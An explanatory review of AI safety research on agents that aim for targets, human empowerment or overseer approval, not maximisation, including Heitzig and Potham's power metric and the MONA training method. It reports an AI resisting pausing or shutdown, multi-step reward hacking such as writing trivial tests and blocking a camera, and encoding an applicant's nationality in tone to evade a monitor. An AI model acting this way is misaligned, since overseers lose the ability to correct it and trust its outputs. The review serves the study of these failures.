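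The agent could also have chosen between the closed and fully open settings. Their targets, 5 and 11, are equally far from 8, so it would have tossed a coin on the first day. On the second day, it would have had to add 4 cm if it had left the inlet closed, and nothing if it had opened the inlet fully. The level would have risen by 4, 6, 10 or 12 cm, again averaging 8. The target therefore doesn't rule out extreme actions, and much of the protection has to come from how the agent selects its candidates.

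If the agent opens the inlet halfway, its target for the second day is 2 cm whether or not it rains. It could get closer to 8 cm by subtracting the rise so far from the original target, but this can produce a target that no action can reach. After a storm that added 10 cm, for example, the agent would have to remove 7 cm. Keeping the same relative position ensures that the new target is always attainable. Heitzig's team proved that the algorithm meets any attainable target on average if the world model's predictions are correct.

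Meeting the target on average is good enough for a household that buys apples every week, because surpluses and shortages cancel out, but it is less reassuring for a task that the agent performs only once.

### Targets for several quantities at once

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the design to tasks with several metrics. The aspiration is then a set of acceptable combinations. For example, an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each allows any mix of apples and oranges that adds up to ten and costs no more than ten euros. Nobody has to decide how many oranges an extra euro is worth, because the agent never combines the metrics into a single score.

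The attainable combinations form a flat-sided solid whose shape can be very complicated. Dima and colleagues approximate part of it with a simpler shape that has one more corner than there are metrics, such as a triangle for two metrics or a tetrahedron for three. Each corner is the average result of a particular reference policy. At each step, the agent uses its safety criteria to pick one action freely, then counterbalances it by picking one action in the direction of each corner. It chooses among these actions at random, with probabilities that keep the average result within the aspiration and make the freely chosen action as likely as possible.

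Dima and colleagues prove that this agent fulfils any attainable aspiration on average. The proof covers finite tasks in which no situation recurs and the agent knows the probability of every result. Preparation time for a task grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, so the method doesn't have to examine every policy. They couldn't prove how many policies the agent has to try before it finds suitable reference policies. They tested 1,000 random ten-step tasks for each number of metrics from one to eight, and the average number of policies tried was always below twice the number of metrics plus one.

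A metric can also be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Its average is then the event's probability, so designers can require at least a 95% chance of bringing home eight apples and at most a 1% chance of breaking anything. This reduces the problem with one-off tasks, though only for events that the designers think to mention. Heitzig recommends setting the required probability of success well below 100%, so that meeting the target doesn't turn into maximising that probability.

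### Safety criteria that do not mention human values

A task usually has only one policy that maximises a given metric, or a few nearly equivalent ones, but many policies that meet a moderate target. Heitzig's team wants agents to use this freedom to choose safe policies, and hopes to do so with generic criteria that don't require a description of what people value.

Dima and colleagues suggest several. An agent could prefer actions that make its total less variable, or that resemble a default policy learned from people. It could also avoid states with a high disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. The disordering potential of a state s is

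H(s) = ln Σ exp(H(s, a)),

where the sum runs over the available actions. H(s, a) is the unpredictability of the next state after action a plus the average disordering potential of that state. If nothing happens by chance, H is the logarithm of the number of action sequences still open to the agent. An agent with ten choices at each of three steps has a disordering potential of 6.9, and one with two choices at each step has 2.1.

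The measure is only loosely related to harm. An agent that can arrange pebbles in a thousand ways also scores 6.9, while an agent whose only choice is whether to launch a missile scores 0.7 if the consequences are predictable. Comparing the agent's behaviour with people's could detect the danger in the second case, but this requires a trustworthy default policy, which is as hard to find as a good base distribution for a quantilizer.

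Even simple criteria can have surprising effects. Heitzig's team considered an agent that has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. They tried two similar rules intended to discourage extreme actions:

| What the agent tries to keep moderate | Apples harvested each day |
|---|---|
| Its targets, relative to what is attainable | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| The daily change, relative to what is attainable | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |

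Both rules led the agent to harvest the maximum on two days, although two a day would have been enough. With the two rules added together, the agent still harvested six on the first day. The team thinks the rules failed mainly because they evaluate only the next step, and has since turned to measures that account for later steps, such as disordering potential.

A risk score L that combines many criteria may still omit something important, and an agent that minimised L would be optimising another misspecified objective. Dima and colleagues therefore recommend against minimising L and suggest choosing each candidate with probability proportional to e^(−βL), much as soft best-of-n chooses among responses. A high β makes the agent close to a minimiser again. A low β limits the damage from a mistake in the criteria, but the agent then more often takes actions that the criteria correctly identify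 as dangerous.

### How the original weakness can return

The evaluation metric can be as incomplete as any proxy. An agent that raises a reservoir's level with sewage meets its target just as well as one that uses clean water. Unlike a maximiser, though, an agent with a target has no reason to prefer sewage just because there is more of it. This advantage shrinks as the target approaches the maximum attainable. In the reservoir example, the agent can average 15 cm only by opening the inlet as far as possible on both days, which is also what a maximiser would do. A designer who wants impressive results will be tempted to set targets near that maximum, much as the designer of a quantilizer will be tempted to lower q.

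The guarantee also depends on the world model. If overnight rain adds an average of 6 cm instead of the forecast 1 cm, the agent that opens the inlet halfway will raise the level by an average of 13 cm. This error would affect any agent that relied on the same forecast. A more specific danger is that the optimiser's curse also applies to the safety criteria, especially if the agent strongly favours actions with low predicted risk.

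The agent might also get something else to do the maximising. A target removes the satisficer's simplest reason for doing this, since a maximiser would overshoot it. But suppose the agent could build a machine that harvests a million apples. Building it with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and otherwise doing nothing, would yield ten apples on average. The theorem permits this plan, so the safety criteria would have to exclude it. Heitzig's team recognises that its agents would need a rule against causing other agents to maximise, but considers this outside the project's current scope.

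### Whether every agent maximises something

Some critics think there is no real distinction between aiming for a target and maximising. They appeal to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern: if an agent's preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions, it chooses as if it were maximising the average of some utility function. On this view, a competent agent that avoids foolish trades always has such a function, so people should ask what it is.

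Heitzig replies that it is mathematically trivial to describe behaviour as maximisation. For any program, one can define a function that equals 1 for the output the program gives and 0 for every other output. The program always maximises this function, but only because the function was built from the program's behaviour. Heitzig counts an agent as a maximiser only if it runs an optimisation algorithm on a function it has been given and acts on the result.

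The usual argument that maximisers are dangerous depends on what kind of function they maximise. Maximising a count of apples can lead to extreme actions because a world covered in orchards scores higher than a world with ten apples. A function written afterwards to fit an agent's behaviour gives its highest score to whatever the agent already does, so it gives no reason to expect extreme actions.

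The theorem may not apply to an agent that aims for an average. Suppose the agent aims for an average of ten apples, and its only options are 4 apples, 16 apples or a coin toss between them. Only the coin toss meets the target, but under the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, a random mixture can never be better than both of the options in it. Critics can reply that this makes the agent irrational, and that an agent able to edit its own code might remove the irrationality. Heitzig's definition doesn't prevent such an edit, but his team wants to write the decision algorithm by hand and keep it fixed, rather than let training produce it.

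Other critics accept the distinction but think it misses the main danger, that a powerful agent's goals may conflict with people's. An agent that aims for exactly a trillion paperclips may still predict that people will stop it, and so have a reason to disempower them. Heitzig agrees that conflicting goals are a severe problem, and thinks an AI system should reject such a task. He presents non-maximising designs as potentially necessary for safety but not sufficient.

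### Do target-seeking agents seek power?

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, gives a mathematical reason to expect conflict from agents that don't maximise. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing a parameter, such as a utility function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If power makes more outcomes available, most parameter settings will lead the agent to outcomes that require power.

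Their example is the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the game can end with the player dying, eating a cherry or eating an apple, and the outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders:

| Decision rule | Survival more likely | Death more likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest-scoring outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Take the lowest-scoring outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
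| Take the outcome worth exactly 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Pick at random from those worth at least 5 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The rules favour survival more often than death only because two of the three outcomes require it. If a million outcomes required survival and one did not, the first three rules would favour survival in a million times as many orders as death. Turner argues that this tendency affects every rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, including satisficing, quantilizing from a uniform base distribution, and choosing the plan whose expected utility is closest to a target.

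The argument concerns agents that can choose outcomes and then bring them about. A player who presses buttons at random will probably die early, because surviving takes a long series of suitable moves. The argument also counts every possible way of assigning utilities to outcomes, but designers choose only a few, and not at random.

Heitzig accepts the conclusion for satisficers and quantilizers, but he doesn't think it applies to his team's agents. He says he has seen no formal proof that it holds for every rule based on expected utility, and he suspects the argument assumes that the agent chooses uniformly at random from some set of policies. This part of the reply is weak, because Turner does state a theorem for such rules. The count in the argument is over possible goals rather than the agent's choices, and the first three rules in the table involve no random choice.

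Heitzig's other point is stronger. His team's agents select actions using safety criteria, which can include measures of the agent's own power, and changing the evaluation metric doesn't change those criteria. Turner himself lists a built-in bias towards outcomes that don't require power as one way to escape the result. But the agent uses the criteria only to choose among plans that meet the target. An agent can make tea without much power, so a preference for low power could work well for that task. If every way of meeting the target requires a lot of power, the criteria can't prevent the agent from seeking it, and the agent or its designers would have to reject the task.

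Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that theorems of this type establish a catastrophic risk from any agent. Even if power is useful for many goals, agents may not pursue it, let alone pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. Staying alive in Pac-Man is certainly far short of that. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. But the bank example depends on having other values that outweigh the gain, and Heitzig's team deliberately uses criteria mostly unrelated to human values. Its agents would have to avoid the robbery because it was risky or unusual, or gave them too much power.

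### Early experiments with learning

The proofs assume that the agent already has a world model. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* describes a two-month internship, supervised by Heitzig, on agents that learn from experience. The agents used versions of Q-learning, a method that estimates the average return from each action in each state.

One version aimed for a return that was a fixed fraction of the way between the worst and best it could get from its next action. In a simple game of choosing between levers, the overall return rose in proportion to the fraction. In a small boat-racing game, the relationship looked quadratic, so designers couldn't tell in advance which fraction would produce a given return.

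Another version started with a target for the whole task and rescaled it after each step, like the reservoir agent. It worked poorly because it underestimated what it could achieve. It took the most rewarding actions at the start of each round, overshot its target, then learned to avoid rewards towards the end. Subtracting each reward from the target was more reliable, although it can produce impossible targets.

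These problems point to a disadvantage of targets. A maximiser can still choose the best action if it underestimates every return by half, because the ranking of actions stays the same, but an agent that rescales a target needs accurate estimates of the returns. In a later version, the agents that supplied the upper and lower limits settled on their final policies within 100,000 steps, but their estimates were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling performed as well as subtraction in the lever and boat-racing games, but it did badly in another simple task, finding the exit of an empty grid.

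Heitzig's team then switched to agents that plan with a known model. Dima and colleagues report that preliminary experiments with a single metric suggest learning is viable after all, but they leave learning with several metrics to future work. They also don't test their safety criteria against each other. The internship experiments measured how closely an agent's return matched its target, so they didn't show whether an agent that hits its target does less damage to things the metric leaves out.

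## Human power as the objective

Someone still has to specify which quantity a target-seeking agent should bring to which level. Another proposal avoids the need to specify an outcome by having the agent try to increase what people are able to bring about, leaving them to decide how to use that ability. Unlike the agent in an assistance game, this agent doesn't try to learn what anyone wants.

### Empowerment as control over the future

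In 2005 Alexander Klyubin and two colleagues proposed a measure of control called empowerment. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, write it as

empowerment = max I(actions; later state),

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that a person's actions reveal about the state of the world some steps later. The maximum covers every way of choosing the actions, including at random. Information theorists call this quantity a channel capacity. Someone with eight buttons that each open a different door has 3 bits of empowerment. If all the buttons open the same door, they have none.

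Supporters argue that empowerment can stand in for people's long-term values. Money, health and knowledge help with almost any distant goal, so an agent that gives people more of them doesn't need to know which goals they have. Values that conflict with empowerment may also be the most likely to change, so building them into a machine could lock in the wrong ones. But people sometimes want to use up their options, and supporters concede that an agent might have to model such short-term wants separately. People may also prefer not to have certain powers, such as the power to destroy something precious with a typo.

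Channel capacity can also be high when a person has no useful control over the future. Suppose a machine encrypts someone's keystrokes and uses the result to pick one of a million futures. Different keystrokes lead to different futures, so the person has about 20 bits of empowerment, but they don't know what to type to get the future they want.

Ellis and colleagues trained coding assistants using empowerment as a proxy for the programmer's reward. A programmer writing predictable code has little influence on the result, so they trained the assistant to complete text only as far as a language model could readily predict it, then leave the next decision to the programmer. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would prefer this assistant to one without this training that was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of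 the other's, and deleted less of the code they had accepted. These results are encouraging for code completion, but the assistant only learned to imitate selected completions. It didn't search for ways to raise anyone's empowerment, so the study can't show what such a search would find.

### From attainable goals to bits of power

Jobst Heitzig, whose team designed the target-seeking agents, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, measure power by the goals a person could attain. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they chose many of their formulas based on the incentives those formulas create. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they derive revised formulas from axioms.

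A goal g is a set of states of the world that a person might want. The agent, which they call a robot, has a model of how the person would behave if they had that goal. The person's capability to attain it from state s is

C(s, g) = 1 if s is in g, and otherwise γ × the average of C(s′, g),

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor just below 1. Capability is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. With γ at 0.99, a goal that is certain but ten steps away counts as 0.90. The axioms for C say, for example, that it is zero only if the person can't reach the goal, and that it depends continuously on the prospects one step later. They leave room for other formulas, and Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest.

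A person's power in bits is

I = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,

where the sum covers all possible goals and ζ is greater than 1. Someone who can surely attain any one of k goals has log₂ k bits, ignoring delay, so eight goals give 3 bits.

This form follows from the axioms. Power must depend on the capabilities but not on which goals they belong to. It must rise with each capability, and unreachable goals must not affect it. These requirements, together with an independence condition, make power a function of a sum with one term for each goal. Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, so each term must curve upwards. Discounting every capability equally must not change which of two situations gives more power, so each term must have the form C^ζ. Power must also add up across two unconnected parts of life, which gives the logarithm.

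Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2. Four goals that each have a 50% chance of being achieved then count as 4 × ¼ = 1, the same as a single certain goal. In the encryption example, the person has a one in a million chance of getting any given future, so all million together add only 0.000001 to the sum. The measure avoids channel capacity's mistake, provided the robot models the person as unable to decipher the machine.

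### Combining people, moments and risks

The power of everyone at one moment is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum covers people. The axioms treat people alike, give no weight to anyone with unlimited power, and require that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total. They allow any ξ above zero, and larger values give more protection to the weakest. The 2025 version required at least 1 and used exactly 1. At that setting, someone with k certain options contributes 1/k to the sum:

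| Certain options each person has | Power in bits | P when ξ is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 3 and 3 | 2.00 |
| 32 and 2 | 5 and 1 | 0.91 |
| 1,000,000 and 2 | 19.9 and 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 | 1.00 |

Giving one person a million options while another has two is worth no more than giving each of them four.

The robot also cares about later moments and uncertain futures. Its long-term measure is

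L = −log₂ of the average of (Σ γᵣᵗ × 2^(−ηP))^ρ,

where the sum runs over future moments t, γᵣ is the robot's own discount factor, and the average covers the futures that might happen. A positive η favours steady power over power that swings between high and low, and a positive ρ favours certainty. Here the axioms permit three kinds of formula, one of which would favour inequality between moments. Heitzig and Potham choose the version that discourages it, and make the same kind of choice about uncertainty. If η and ρ are both 1, a coin toss between 3 bits and 1 bit at a single moment is worth 1.68 bits, less than a certain 2.

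Finally, the robot chooses action a with probability proportional to

2^(βQ(a)),

where Q(a) is the long-term power it expects after the action, adjusted for risk in a similar way, and β controls how strongly it favours the highest value. With β at 5, an action worth one bit more than another is 32 times as likely.

### Predicted behaviour and the evidence for it

Heitzig and Potham expect this robot to follow instructions and accept correction, though nobody tells it to do either. The support for their predictions varies:

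| Behaviour | Support |
|---|---|
| Offers a limited number of options | Derived in a model with one person |
| Asks for confirmation, then obeys | Derived in a model with one person |
| Binds itself to respond predictably, for example to commands | Derived for a perfectly rational person and a robot that fully maximises |
| Allows pausing but prevents its own destruction | Derived for one person and a robot that fully maximises |
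| Opens a locked door and gets out of the way | Simulated |
| Follows social norms, shares resources evenly, limits access to dangerous things | Argued |
| Gives people false beliefs about each other, or gains more power than they do | Argued |

The simulation in the 2025 version used a small grid with one robot and one person behind a locked door. The robot knew only that the person might want to reach any open square. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Because the experiment included only one person, it couldn't test how the robot would balance one person's power against another's.

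The prediction about confirmation comes from a model where a person wants one of two things and gives the wrong command 10% of the time. If the robot asks for confirmation once and starts again whenever the answers differ, the person ends up with the right result 98.8% of the time. Asking twice would be more accurate, but with a discount factor γ of 0.99, the extra delay outweighs the gain. Commitments help because a person who knows how the robot will respond to each command can plan better and so attain more goals. A robot that ignores people's actual goals could therefore come to follow orders.

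The result about options shows how far the measure can depart from what people want. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to choose the option they want as any particular other one. With ζ at 2, their power depends on the number of options as follows:

| Options offered | Chance of getting the one they want | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 |
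| 100 | 17% | 1.50 |

A robot maximising channel capacity would offer as many options as it could. Heitzig and Potham's robot stops at about 19, which they say avoids overwhelming the person, but the person then makes the wrong choice almost half the time. Someone has to choose the value of ζ, and a higher value would make the robot offer fewer options.

### Whether the robot lets people pause it

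In the model of pausing, a person has more power while the robot is helping than while it is paused or destroyed. A working pause button also gives the person one extra bit of power, because it lets them choose whether the robot runs. The robot keeps the button working unless it expects people to pause it too often or considers its help too valuable. In Heitzig and Potham's numerical example, where the help is worth 10 bits, the robot keeps the button working if it expects to be paused for less than about one step in 11.

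Their proof, however, calculates the cost of a moment by raising the number of bits to a power, whereas their objective raises 2 to a multiple of the number of bits. Using the objective's own formula makes the robot much less tolerant. With ξ and η at 1 and γᵣ close to 1, the limits are:

| The robot's help multiplies the person's attainable goals by | It keeps the pause button if it expects to be paused less than |
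|---|---|
| 2 | Always keeps it |
| 4 | 33% of the time |
| 32 | 3.2% of the time |
| 1,024 | 0.1% of the time |

The general conclusion still holds, but the more useful the robot thinks it is, the less likely it is to accept correction. Heitzig and Potham reply that the robot resists being paused or destroyed only when this increases human power by its own measure, and that it is therefore unclear whether the behaviour is undesirable. As in the off-switch game, this is reassuring only if the robot's measure and predictions are right, because a robot that overestimates its usefulness would disable the button as a result.

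### What an optimiser could exploit

Human power is a proxy for how well people's lives go. The robot doesn't need a list of human values, but its designers still have to supply a set of possible goals, a model of human behaviour and several parameters. The robot could exploit an error in any of them.

The measure depends on how finely the designers divide up goals. If the set contains 1,000 ways of decorating a house and ten states of health, being able to attain any of the decorating goals is worth 10 bits and any of the health goals 3.3 bits. Dividing the health goals into 2,000 finer ones would reverse the order without changing anything in the person's life. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this distortion and suggest treating every state in the robot's world model as a possible goal. The same problem then arises in the world model, which also has to describe some parts of life in more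 detail than others.

The behaviour model creates a different weakness, because people can sometimes achieve more when they are wrong about each other. For example, if everyone wrongly believes that their neighbours will save water, they may all save it and be better off. The robot would have a reason to spread that false belief. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the robot predicts. They also warn that the robot might end up with a convenient but inaccurate model of people. In the 2025 version, the designers themselves build in the unrealistic assumption that the modelled person expects the robot to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. This gives the robot a reason to make commitments.

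The formulas for P and L also have a weakness in that they give a better score when there are fewer people or fewer moments. Each person at each moment adds a penalty that shrinks as their power grows but never reaches zero. One person with 3 bits of power gives a P of 3, two such people give 2, and eight give 0. A robot that could influence how many people are born would therefore have a reason to keep the number down. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties with population ethics in very large settings but do not resolve them.

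The preference for fewer moments could be worse. Take one person with 2 bits of power, with η and ρ at 1 and γᵣ at 0.99. The total cost, which the robot wants to keep low, depends on how its world model represents a catastrophe:

| Future | Total cost |
|---|---|
| The person keeps 2 bits forever | 25 |
| The person loses all power at the next step and stays that way | 99 |
| The person loses all power at the next step, where the model ends | 1.2 |

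If the world model treats the end of the world as the end of the calculation, the robot prefers the world ending to a good life that continues. Designers can prevent this by modelling every catastrophe as lasting forever, as Heitzig and Potham do with the robot's destruction in their analysis of the two buttons. But this works only if the model represents every catastrophe that way, and a learned model might not.

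### Hoarding options

An agent that values people's options may want people to keep those options instead of using them. Savings, for example, can pay for many different things until someone spends them. Having a child or moving abroad also closes off alternatives, and people may value such choices partly because they are hard to undo.

Heitzig and Potham's definition of capability rules out the crudest version of this. A goal counts only to the extent that the person would attain it given what the robot actually does. If the robot always refused to let people spend their savings, the things they could have bought would no longer count as attainable, and their power would fall immediately, so Heitzig and Potham conclude that the robot will eventually obey.

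The robot may still act slowly. Suppose someone's savings could pay for any one of eight things, giving them 3 bits of power that they lose when they buy one. With γ at 0.99 and ζ at 2, making them wait ten steps for a purchase reduces their power by only 0.29 bits and lets them keep the other 2.71 bits in the meantime. A robot that cares about the person's later power therefore has a reason to delay. Heitzig and Potham don't test this in their model of confirmation, because they assume the robot cares only about the present.

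Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise between their proposal and assistance games. The robot would start out ignorant of people's goals, then give more weight to those it comes to think people have. This would reduce its incentive to preserve options nobody wants, but the robot would again depend on inferring people's goals from their behaviour, which they had hoped to avoid.

### Empowering one person at another's expense

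Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied what happens to bystanders when an assistant serves a single user. In their simulation, the assistant moves boxes around a five-by-five grid while the user and a bystander walk towards their own goals. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. For each level of ability, they generated 100 layouts:

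| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, user's empowerment as objective | Bystander disempowered, user's inferred goal as objective |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. In another, an assistant left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user would never need to go there.

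The definition counts any fall in empowerment, however small, so rates near 50% are hard to interpret. The contrast in the last row is more informative. Yang and colleagues think the assistants inferring goals treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The assistants maximising empowerment already assumed the bystander would move at random, so they had less reason to interfere. More ability therefore didn't always do more harm, and the assistant's assumptions about the bystander seem to have mattered a great deal.

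Yang and colleagues also tried an objective that added the user's and bystander's empowerment with equal weights. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, and had no significant effect in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward.

Heitzig and Potham's formula protects the people with the least power more than a simple sum would, since a sum would rate 5 bits and 1 bit the same as 3 and 3. But this protection is limited when ξ is 1. If three people have two options each, no gain to just one of the others can justify taking away one person's last choice, but raising both of the others to five options can. The reciprocals of the option counts add up to 1.5 before that change and 1.4 after it, and the formula rates the lower total as better.

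To protect that last choice against gains to as many as eight billion other people, ξ would have to be about 33. The robot would then devote almost all its effort to whoever had the least power, even if it could do very little for them. Heitzig and Potham defend strong protection by appealing to minimal individual rights, but nobody has tested their aggregate in an experiment with several people.

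The aggregate also leaves out the robot's own power. A research robot might share all its findings and still gain more power than people do, because only it could understand some of them. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this matters if people's power is growing too. To limit people's dependence on the robot, they separately propose having it assume that it may stop working or become corrupted at any time, which gives it a reason to leave people able to cope without it.

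### How much soft maximisation helps

Heitzig and Potham chose a soft rule rather than full maximisation because they expect their measure to miss some aspects of power. Full maximisation could drive those aspects to a terrible level, as happens in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

How much this helps depends on the size of the error. Suppose the robot has 1,000 equally good actions and one harmful action that it overrates. The probability that it takes the harmful one is:

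| Harmful action's score above the others | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| 2 bits | 0.4% | 51% |
| 4 bits | 1.6% | 99.9% |
| 10 bits | 51% | Almost 100% |

With β at 5, as in the 2025 simulation, softness protects well against a one-bit error but barely against a four-bit error. A four-bit error means overestimating the number of attainable goals sixteenfold, which a badly divided goal set could easily cause. Unlike a quantilizer, this rule puts no useful limit on how much more likely a badly overrated action can become. It also starts by weighting all available actions equally, rather than using a trusted source in which dangerous actions are rare, so if most of the available actions are harmful, choosing more softly makes harm more likely.

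Repetition weakens the protection further. A robot with a 3.1% chance of taking an irreversible harmful action at each step has a 96% chance of taking it within 100 steps. Lowering β to 1 reduces the 100-step chance to 18%, but the robot would be nearly useless in this example, because it would be just as unlikely to choose an action that really was one bit better than the rest.

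## Human approval, and agents that do not search for the highest score

Heitzig and Potham's robot works out for itself how each action would affect people's power, so it can act on a bad calculation that no person would have accepted. In 2014, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an "approval-directed" agent, which would instead do whatever a person would consider a good idea.

### Doing what an overseer would rate highly

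The agent predicts how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* notes that a formal version would need formal definitions of both the overseer and "upon reflection". The rating is a proxy, and it can be wrong because the overseer judges badly, the agent predicts the overseer badly, or the designers define reflection badly. Christiano worries that people who thought for a very long time might reach conclusions that would surprise them now, so he prefers to predict what they would say after a few hours.

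An approval-directed agent takes only actions that look good to its overseer. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if it knew better ones. Christiano accepts this loss because he expects the design to fail gently. An overseer who rates actions carelessly gets a careless agent, and people soon notice. An agent with the wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the mistake, since people would correct it. The approval-directed agent will also change its own design, or accept a wiser overseer, if the current overseer approves. Christiano therefore suggests starting with simple agents and simple overseers and improving both together.

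The overseer's ratings still have to reflect how bad each mistake would be, and working that out is part of writing a utility function. Suppose the agent thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer would instead give the detour 0.999 when the bridge is sound, the detour's expected rating rises to about 0.999, which is higher than crossing's 0.99, so the agent takes the detour.

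### Rating plans and rating steps

Christiano's careless overseer is harmless only if nothing is searching for the overseer's mistakes. Suppose an agent has ten options at each of 20 steps, and the overseer wildly overrates one plan in a billion. There are 10²⁰ possible plans, so the overseer wildly overrates about 100 billion of them, and a thorough search for the highest rating will return one of those.

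Now suppose the agent asks for a rating of each option at each step, and the judge overrates one option in a billion. The agent compares only 200 options in the whole task, so its chance of encountering an overrated one is about one in five million. A series of harmless-looking steps can still add up to something bad, like the ten-step fraud that defeated the step-by-step quantilizer. But the approval-directed agent will take those steps only if each one gets the highest rating at the time, so the payoff at the end gives it no reason to start.

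This protection depends on steps being small. If a single action is a 300-word message, and the agent has a vocabulary of 1,000 words, it can choose among 10⁹⁰⁰ messages, including some that would manipulate the person rating them.

Christiano recognised that an agent looking for the highest rating might find actions that the overseer doesn't understand and so rates too highly. He suggested making the agent's internal decisions approval-directed too, so that it would choose what to think about based on what the overseer would approve of. No sensible overseer would approve of a search for their own blind spots. The idea can't apply to every internal decision, since predicting approval itself takes many small computations that nobody can rate.

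### Training on approval without later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (*MONA*), and tested it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, an action gets credit only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's rating of how useful it looks for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only through steps whose purpose the overseer can see.

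MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return by combining two or more steps that would not be enough separately. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Correct tests earn 1 point, whether they are trivial or thorough. The agent's program then passes all the trivial tests, for another point, or 60% of the thorough ones, for 0.6. Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they lead to a total of 2 points rather than 1.6. Under MONA, only the first point counts when the agent is writing tests, so the agent has no reason to make them trivial.

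Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using causal diagrams. At any step, a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. It therefore still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

They compared the two methods in three environments, giving both the same rewards. The first two used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model, and the third was a small simulated grid:

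| Task | Multi-step hack | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a coding problem, then solve it | Write correct but trivial tests | High measured reward, poor results on hidden tests | Lower measured reward, better results on hidden tests |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the rewritten text | Hide the nationality in the rewriting | Decisions depended on nationality | Decisions did not depend on nationality |
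| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera, which ends the task | Block the camera with a box, then push in both | Learned the hack when the planning horizon was long enough | Did not learn the hack |

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The agent with ordinary training scored higher than any agent could without using nationality, though a monitor found almost no mention of nationality. The agent had learned to convey it through tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English teacher's finances with suspicion. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

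These are small tests. Farquhar and colleagues built a multi-step hack into each environment, and the language model tasks had only two steps. They also told the coding model that it was a bad programmer, to leave training room to improve it. But the methods differed only in whether later rewards affected earlier steps, so the comparison isolates the cause well. In the coding task, both agents tried the hack during training, but only the one with ordinary training learned it.

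### What MONA gives up

The overseer has to base approval on their own prediction of how useful a step is, without observing its results. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished each task, and the resulting score was used as approval for the agent. The agent learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, and the frozen model detected it. Getting approval from a better forecaster can bring back the same problem. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without telling the overseer why.

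Relying on the overseer's foresight reduces performance. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. They still expect MONA to allow better-than-human performance, since people can recognise many good steps that they wouldn't have thought of.

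The overseer's foresight doesn't have to be perfect. In the box-pushing task, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval and let the agent plan several steps ahead. With larger errors, the agent had to plan further ahead to perform well, but even with large errors, some planning horizon was long enough to do the task and too short to produce the hack. A designer would have to find that horizon without being able to identify every hack.

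MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as flattering a user or writing a program that looks up the expected test answers. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough to judge and too small to do unacceptable damage, which may severely limit a very capable agent. MONA also does not guarantee that an agent will avoid multi-step hacks. It removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would create for them, but a model could have learned to favour them elsewhere in its training.

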